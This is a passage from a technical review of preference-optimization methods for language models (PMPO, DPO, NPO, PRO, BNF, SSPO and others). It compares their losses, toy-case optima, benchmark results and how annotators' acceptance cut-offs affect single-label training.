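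DRO's weak point is V, which could memorise each score when there is only one answer per prompt, leaving the policy nothing to learn. DRO therefore relies on V generalising from similar prompts. If every answer in the data is a failure, V settles at their common score and the policy stays at the reference.

### NPO and learning from rejected answers alone

Abdolmaleki and colleagues present learning from negative examples alone as something that earlier methods didn't do well. The best test of this claim is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues published in April 2024, half a year before PMPO. They designed it for unlearning, where a developer wants a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data. NPO takes the DPO loss, drops the winning answer and rescales what remains:

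$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\sigma(-\tau g(y))\big]$$

NPO's gradient lowers the probability of each rejected answer with weight 2σ(τg), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. When the answer has a tenth of its original probability, the weight is 0.18 at τ = 1 and 0.89 at τ = 0.1. In the limit as τ goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent on the loss of the rejected answers, which soon makes the model collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards this collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

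On TOFU, a benchmark where models have to forget facts about invented authors, earlier methods struggled to remove even 10% of the training data. Methods based on NPO gave reasonable results when removing 50%, though their best versions also trained on data the model was supposed to keep.

So the claim is too strong as a statement about stability. NPO, a reject-only loss, already worked for unlearning without the kind of KL term that Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider necessary. The claim still holds for improving a policy, because unlearning only has to remove an answer and leave the rest of the model intact, whereas preference optimization also has to replace that answer with a better one. NPO also only slows the drift. In the toy case, with exact gradients and one adjustable score per answer, B and D disappear, but A's probability relative to C's keeps growing, ever more slowly but without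 limit. PMPO with β of at least 1/Z′ has a definite optimum that keeps A and C in proportion.

### Splitting DPO's loss in two

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from DPO itself and show that its loss already contains a term for single answers. If y₁ beats y₂ with probability p, and z is τ times the gap between their log-ratios, the expected DPO loss on the pair is

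$$-p\log\sigma(z)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-z) = -\big(p-\tfrac12\big)z + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(z)\big) + \log 2$$

The KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(z), so it doesn't depend on which answer won. The other term is linear in z, so we can average it over opponents, which leaves each answer with a single score s(y), its chance of beating a random answer minus one half. In the toy case, s is 0.21 for A, 0.01 for C, −0.18 for B and −0.33 for D. Guo and colleagues call the linear term the optimizer and the KL term the regularizer. Since the optimizer needs only one number per answer, a yes-or-no label or a critic's score can replace s.

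The split also gives another explanation of likelihood displacement. In the full loss, the regulariser covers all pairs of possible answers, but DPO applies it only to pairs in the dataset, so training only on comparisons between A and B leaves the total probability of C and D unconstrained. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) restores the missing part by treating all unlabelled answers as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers. This would fix the combined probability of C and D, although probability could still shift from C to D.

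When texts are long, any particular answer has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has almost all the probability under both policies, and its log-ratio is close to zero. The regulariser then mostly pulls each labelled answer's log-ratio back towards zero. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the optimizer and the regulariser both grow like −log π, so PRO has an optimum if the regulariser's weight is large enough. PMPO's condition on β arises for the same reason.

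Guo and colleagues tested this with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a set of dialogue preferences split into single labels. When they discarded 99% of the accepted answers and kept the τ that had suited the full data, PRO's win rate was 5.57% and KTO's was 22.56%, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. A larger τ didn't fix the problem. Raising the weight of PRO's regulariser from 2.5 to 17.5 lifted its win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had reached with all the data. Discarding 99% of the rejected answers instead did little harm, with win rates of 48.87% for PRO and 48.33% for KTO before any retuning. This asymmetry is consistent with the PMPO experiments, where learning from rejected answers needed a strong penalty and learning from accepted ones didn't.

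The test still does not cover learning from rejected answers alone. PRO subtracts the average label from every label. With a hundred rejected answers for each accepted one, an accepted answer therefore gets a hundred times the weight of a rejected one, so the two groups have equal influence. With no accepted answers, every label equals the average and the optimizer vanishes.

### A push that fades token by token

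Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, locate the trouble with rejected answers in the logarithm. Under the ordinary log-likelihood loss, the push on a token's score has size 1 − π. It weakens as an accepted token becomes likely, but strengthens as a rejected token becomes unlikely. Their Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss is a cross-entropy, with a positive sign for accepted answers and a negative one for rejected answers, in which the usual target of 1 for the actual token becomes min(π/π_ref, 1). The other tokens share the remainder in proportion to their current probabilities. Apart from division by the answer's length, the push on the token's score becomes

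$$\begin{cases}\pi\,(1-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} & \text{if } \pi<\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\\ 1-\pi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a rejected token with a reference probability of 0.5, the push starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 by the time the token's probability is 0.05, where the ordinary loss would push with 0.95. This is close to the fading weight in TOPR, but it applies to each token separately and needs no τ. The drawback is that if shared parameters lower the probability of a token in an accepted answer to 0.05, the push to restore it is also only 0.05.

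Mao and colleagues compared BNF with methods including SimPO, a pairwise method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an automatic judge on Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Arena-Hard, length-controlled | GSM8K | Hardest MATH problems |
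|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.9 | 78.5 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 8.5 |
| IPO | 50.1 | 79.9 | 9.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 | 6.0 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 | 10.0 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 9.3 |
| BNF, no pairs | 49.3 | 80.1 | 9.4 |

For the last row, they randomly deleted one answer from every pair. This also halved the data, so the lower Arena-Hard score may not be due to the missing comparisons.

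### A few pairs and many unlabelled answers

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO) addresses a different shortage, where a developer has a few comparisons and a large stock of answers that nobody has judged. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, score answers with SimPO's reward. They estimate how the rewards of winning and losing answers are distributed in the pairs and find the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. Unlabelled answers above it count as wins and the others as losses. The loss is a weighted sum of a pairwise loss and a classification loss on these inferred labels:

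$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SSPO}} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unpaired}}$$

The weight γ starts near 1 and can fall to the pairs' share of the data. With 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers, that share is under 3%.

With those 611 pairs, a Mistral model reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 17.0% for DPO and 16.4% for KTO. No rival method exceeded 19.1%, even with ten times as many pairs. On Llama 3 with 611 pairs, the method had no advantage, scoring 14.8% against 14.9% for the best rival.

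It is less clear that SSPO learns preferences from the unpaired answers. They came from a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, so most were probably good, and the main comparison includes no model trained simply to imitate them. SSPO also infers labels from the policy's own probabilities, which favours answers the policy was already likely to produce. In a small test where the preferred word was always the shortest of ten, Lee and colleagues swapped winner and loser in half of the pairs, so the labels carried essentially no information about which word was better. SSPO still scored 75.7% with 10 pairs, but only 56.3% with 100. Something other than the labels must have produced the higher score, perhaps the model's existing tendency to favour short words.

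### Several methods on the same data

Guo and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with each method and tuned τ separately. The table gives the best result for each (TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions):

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 43.45 |
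| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 41.00 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 26.43 | 42.35 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 43.81 |
| PRO, single labels | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 42.72 |

PRO does about as well with single labels as with pairs, which is the cleanest evidence here that splitting the pairs barely hurts performance. The order of the other methods depends on the benchmark. KTO trails DPO on AlpacaEval 2 here and on Arena-Hard in the BNF experiments, but leads it on IFEval and, with Llama 3, on GSM8K. One plausible reason is that KTO changes the model less, so its gains and losses are both smaller. But KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K in the original KTO experiments doesn't generalise. On a Mistral model, Mao and colleagues measured 42.6 for KTO and 42.2 for DPO.

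Each of these comparisons comes from a paper proposing one of the methods compared, and that method came out best or nearly so. None of the comparisons included PMPO or DRO. The labels came from splitting pairs or applying a cutoff to scores, not from real users' feedback, so the problem that prompt weights are meant to solve has hardly been tested outside simulations.

The last column below follows from the losses where no experiment exists:

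| Method | Feedback | Reference policy | What limits the push against rejected answers | Only one kind of label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | the gap to the winning answer | no |
| PMPO | labels, or scores turned into labels | yes | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | yes, but rejected-only training needs a large β |
| KTO | labels | yes | a weight that fades away from z₀ | possible in form, but it failed with 1% of the accepted answers |
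| BCO | labels | yes | a weight that fades below δ | no, since δ and the prompt weights need both |
| NCA | several scored answers per prompt | yes | a finite target for each answer | no, since equal scores give no signal |
| DRO | one scored answer | yes | a finite target for each answer | no, since V absorbs a constant score |
| NPO | rejected answers | yes | a weight that fades as the answer becomes rare | yes, rejected only, though drift continues |
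| PRO | pairs, labels or scores | yes | the restored regulariser | no, but 1% of the other kind was enough after tuning |
| BNF | labels | yes, per token | a push that fades for each token | possible in form, untested |
| SSPO | a few pairs and many unjudged answers | no, by default | a weight that fades below the threshold | no, since the threshold needs pairs |

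## Whether the inference view generalises DPO

Abdolmaleki and colleagues present PMPO as more than another method for single labels. They use the inference framework "to generalize preference optimization even further", and say that PMPO's main advantage over DPO is that it fits no explicit model of preferences and makes no further assumptions about the distribution of the labels. Written out as an argument, the claim is roughly this:

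1. DPO needs pairs because it models how a judge chooses between two answers.
2. PMPO has no such model, so it needs only an accept or reject label for each answer.
3. A developer who has pairs can still use PMPO, by accepting each winner and rejecting each loser.
4. PMPO therefore covers every case that DPO covers, and others besides.

DPO needs pairs because it uses the second answer to cancel the normaliser N(x), not because of its Bradley–Terry choice model. IPO has no Bradley–Terry model and still needs two answers per prompt, while KTO and DRO keep DPO's reward formula and need only one. The inference view also has a normaliser, but with binary labels it is Z, the share of answers accepted, which a developer can estimate by counting.

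### More kinds of data, or DPO as a special case

"Generalises" can mean that a method accepts more kinds of data than DPO, or that it becomes DPO at some setting. PMPO clearly generalises DPO in the first sense, since it can use single labels, labels of only one kind, or three accepted answers and one rejected answer.

However, DPO is not a special case of PMPO. In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. PMPO's weights on accepted and rejected answers do not depend on the policy, whatever the values of α and β.

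The two methods also have different optimal policies. Suppose both answers in every pair come independently from π_ref, and let w(y) be the chance that y beats a random answer from π_ref. If the winners become accepted answers and the losers rejected ones, PMPO's best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{2w(y)+c}{1+c},\qquad c=\beta-2(1-\alpha)$$

as long as no probability comes out negative. PMPO therefore multiplies each reference probability by a linear function of the win rate. In the toy case with Bradley–Terry judges, the win rates are 0.325 for B, 0.515 for C and 0.706 for A. These are evenly spaced, so PMPO's multipliers must be evenly spaced as well. DPO's multipliers at τ = 1 are 0.26, 0.71 and 1.93, which no α and β can reproduce.

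The inference view as a whole is closer to DPO than PMPO's labels are. With exponentiated Bradley–Terry rewards as likelihoods and η = τ, the E-step gives exactly DPO's target policy. But this requires a reward for every sampled answer, and DPO was designed to avoid training a reward model.

Other frameworks do contain DPO. The ΨPO objective of Azar and colleagues has the same optimal policy as DPO for one choice of Ψ when Bradley–Terry holds. Guo and colleagues rewrite DPO's loss exactly before extending it to other feedback, so their derivation generalises DPO in both senses. Li, Wang and Liu also aim for a single probabilistic framework in *PIPA*. They observe that researchers developed offline algorithms for different data settings without a unified understanding, and they recast alignment as maximum likelihood estimation with prior information.

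### The mean and the variance

The appendix to the PMPO paper does connect PMPO to a pairwise method, but the method is IPO. Take α = 1/2 and a pair of answers y_w and y_l. Expanding the square in IPO's loss and doubling PMPO's loss gives, apart from constants,

$$\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = -h_\pi + \tau\,h_\pi^2, \qquad 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PMPO}} = -h_\pi + 2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

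The learning term −h_π is the same in both, and only the penalties differ. For any random quantity, the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so if both answers come independently from π_ref,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\pi^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right]$$

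IPO penalises the variance of the log-ratio and PMPO its mean. Close to the reference policy the mean is about half the variance, so the two losses nearly coincide when β = 2τ. The toy case shows how far the agreement extends, with the same Bradley–Terry judges:

| Answer | π_ref | PMPO, β = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.5 | PMPO, β = 0.653 | IPO, τ = 0.327 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
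| B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |

The policies stay close until β falls to the smallest value for which PMPO has an optimum, where PMPO gives D zero probability. IPO's penalty grows as the square of the log-ratio, so for any τ above zero it eventually outweighs the learning term as an answer becomes rare. IPO therefore needs no minimum penalty, but it can never reduce the probability of a known failure to zero.

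Penalising the mean also lets PMPO work without pairs, because one answer gives an unbiased estimate of a mean, whereas estimating a variance takes at least two answers to the same prompt. Likelihood displacement produces a kind of shift that changes the mean but not the squared gaps. For example, if A and B both become ten times less likely, the gap between their log-ratios stays the same, but each answer's log(π_ref/π) rises by 2.3.

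The link is informative, but it holds only for independent draws from the reference policy. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained DPO on the best and worst of four samples, which don't meet this condition. Pairs written by two different models don't meet it either.

### Turning comparisons into labels

A developer who labels B "accepted" because it beats D adds a claim that the judge never made. How much this matters depends on which labels the training uses. Suppose the data for the toy prompt consist only of comparisons between two bad answers, or only of comparisons between two good ones, and the better answer always wins:

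| Data | Training | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B beats D | both labels, α = 0.5, β = 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B beats D | accepted only, β = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A beats C | both labels, α = 0.5, β = 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| A beats C | rejected only, β = 5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

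With both labels at equal weight, PMPO moves probability from the loser to the winner and leaves the probabilities of the other answers unchanged. B becomes more common, which is bad if B is a dangerous instruction, but D was worse. Training on the winners alone teaches the policy to give a bad answer every time. Training on the losers alone removes C, a good answer, and moves some of the freed probability to B and D. Learning from one kind of label is PMPO's most distinctive feature, but converted comparisons are least suitable for that use.

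DPO's loss on comparisons between B and D constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. The ideal policy, which gives B 0.078 and D 0.010, satisfies this constraint even though it makes both answers rarer, but training on these comparisons alone won't find it. If B wins 73% of the time, as Bradley–Terry implies, and the policy has one adjustable score per answer, DPO at τ = 1 raises B to 0.43 and lowers A to 0.35, and the average reward falls to 0.81. PMPO with both labels and β = 5 raises B only to 0.35 and leaves A at 0.40, because its penalty covers the whole distribution. DPO doesn't falsely treat B as good, but this helps only when other comparisons show that A and C are better.

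In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reject label on the less favoured of two refusals would have been wrong in the same way as the label on C.

Chance also causes this kind of error. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two types of reward hacking caused by statistical fluctuations in a preference dataset: poor choices look better than they are, or decent choices look worse. In the toy case, B beats C 27% of the time, and each of those results would give a bad answer an accept label and a good one a reject label. Collecting more judgements corrects that error, but it doesn't help with B and D, where the comparison is right and only the label is wrong.

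Even when preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has a definite win rate against the reference policy, which is all PMPO requires. Azar and colleagues test DPO and IPO on four answers. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picked the fourth answer, while DPO picked the first because of its 99% win rate against the second.

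PMPO would favour the fourth answer too, since that answer's win rate against a uniform reference policy is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the first. DPO's exact optimum also puts the fourth answer first when every pair appears equally often, because a fitted Bradley–Terry model then ranks answers by total wins. The reported result probably comes from sampling or the training run, so it is weak evidence that circular preferences mislead DPO in particular.

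Circular preferences make PMPO's policy swing between responses when developers refresh the reference policy. Suppose C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. If A is common, C wins often and becomes common, and then B starts to win. With exact updates on both labels at equal weight, the product of the three responses' probabilities falls in every round unless all three are equal, so the swings get wider. IPO with a refreshed reference policy behaves the same way.

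### What PMPO drops, keeps and replaces

PMPO drops some of DPO's assumptions, but others return in a different form:

| DPO assumes | In PMPO | What PMPO needs |
|---|---|---|
| two answers to the same prompt | dropped | one label per answer |
| choices that follow the logistic curve | replaced | one cut-off between good and bad, the same for all judges |
| one reward per answer, whatever its opponent | replaced | one success likelihood per answer |
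| a known reference policy | kept, with more demands | labelled answers sampled from that policy, and a usable estimate of KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| data that cover the answers the policy might give | kept in part | the KL term protects unlabelled answers, but nothing shows which of them are good |

PMPO can still assume a logistic curve indirectly through its critic, as it did in the Gemma experiment, where the critic was a Bradley–Terry reward model. It avoids this assumption only when the labels come directly from people, from an automatic checker or from a value function learned from rewards.

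Unlike DPO, PMPO needs a KL estimate when it trains on rejected answers, which adds a practical burden. DPO needs only the reference model's log-probability for each answer, a single number that developers can compute once and store. PMPO's exact version needs the reference model's full next-token distribution at every position. For an answer of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 50 million numbers, so developers would normally keep the reference model running during training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for a good KL estimate as a limitation. On their conference poster, they say only that negative learning "benefits from accurate KL estimation", which is milder than the strict condition in the paper's appendix.

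### Labels on another model's answers

Under Bradley–Terry, DPO's target doesn't depend on who wrote the answers. Comparisons between answers A and B imply the same ratio of target probabilities whether the pair is common or rare, provided the data connect all the answers. PMPO's target does depend on who wrote the answers, because the method subtracts the rejected answers from the reference policy.

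Suppose the labelled answers for the toy prompt come from a weaker model, which gives A and C 10% of the time each, B 20% and D 60%. The rejected set is then 75% D and 25% B, almost the reverse of what the reference policy would produce. Removing D without making its weight negative requires β = 7.5 in reject-only training, compared with 2.5 when the answers come from the reference policy. At β = 7.5, B ends at 0.31, slightly above its starting probability, although the judge rejected it every time.

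A developer who knows both models' probabilities can weight each label by their ratio, so that a rejected D counts one sixth as much and a rejected B one and a half times as much. This restores the right target, but the estimate becomes very noisy when the models differ a lot, as they usually do over long texts. The developer can instead treat the source model as the reference policy and estimate the penalty by imitating its unlabelled answers, as in the robot stacking experiment. The policy then stays close to a model the developer may not want to copy.

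Arnal and colleagues, whose AsymRE method targets this setting, say that training on another policy's answers is simpler and makes better use of data, but often performs worse. Logs of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably have this problem in a mild form, because users rated whichever version of the model was live at the time.

### Annotators with different cut-offs

Suppose a strict annotator accepts only answers with a reward above 1.5, a lenient one accepts anything above −0.5, and each labels a random half of the answers to the toy prompt. Both consider C better than B, but the strict annotator rejects both and the lenient one accepts both, so B and C each get a success likelihood of 0.5. One round of accepted-only training leaves B at 0.23 and C at 0.15. If the annotators compared B and C instead, both would pick C, because an annotator's cut-off cancels in a comparison just as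 N(x) does.

If the annotators instead work on different prompts, the rejected share is 0.6 on the strict annotator's prompts and 0.1 on the lenient one's. The smallest β that gives reject-only training an optimum is then about 1.7 for the first group of prompts and 10 for the second.

People's cut-offs do seem to differ this much. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares single ratings with pairwise choices for aesthetic judgements. Pairwise choices were somewhat more consistent, with each annotator's ranking correlating with the group consensus at between 0.78 and 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for single ratings. People differed more in how they used the scale. The average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 across annotators, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. A rule that accepts everything rated 3 or higher would probably reject most of what the harshest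 annotator saw and accept most of what the most generous one saw. Pairwise annotators also differed in how often they declared ties, from 0% to 25.7% of the time, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

Single and paired judgements may also measure different things. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated two answers side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the implied winner with the one implied by ratings of each answer alone. The results disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons, though some of these may be cases where one procedure gave a tie and the other a winner. The paper suggests that annotators attend to different qualities when they see a second answer. If so, the two procedures differ by more than noise, and a developer has to decide which judgement matters. Users normally see one answer at a time, which is an argument for single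 ratings.

Neither study asked people for a simple accept-or-reject label. Such a label could be more reliable than a seven-point rating because it needs fewer fine distinctions, but it depends entirely on the cut-off, and the aesthetic annotators differed most on that.

Model judges lose little ranking accuracy when they score one answer at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports average scores on four benchmarks for several 27-billion-parameter judges. A model that reads both answers together scored 69.0, a Bradley–Terry model that scores each answer separately scored 68.6, and a model that writes a critique before giving a score reached 69.9. However, these benchmarks test whether a judge prefers the right answer, and a judge can do that perfectly without a sensible threshold between good and bad answers. The paper describes the difficulty of setting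 a trusted acceptance threshold as a key limitation of Bradley–Terry scores.

Its remedy is a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The researchers label some of the preference data as good, normal or bad, and train the model to place each answer in the matching part of the scale. The extra labels changed the benchmark average by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. This small effect is unsurprising because the benchmarks test ranking, which doesn't need a fixed scale. For the same reason, they can't show whether the threshold is in the right place.

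A developer who wants to train with PMPO on human judgements could similarly use comparisons to order the answers and a smaller number of absolute verdicts to place the cut-off. Estimating a separate cut-off for each annotator would also help, although the developer would then be fitting a model of the judges after all. An automatic checker makes this unnecessary because it applies the same cut-off to every answer.
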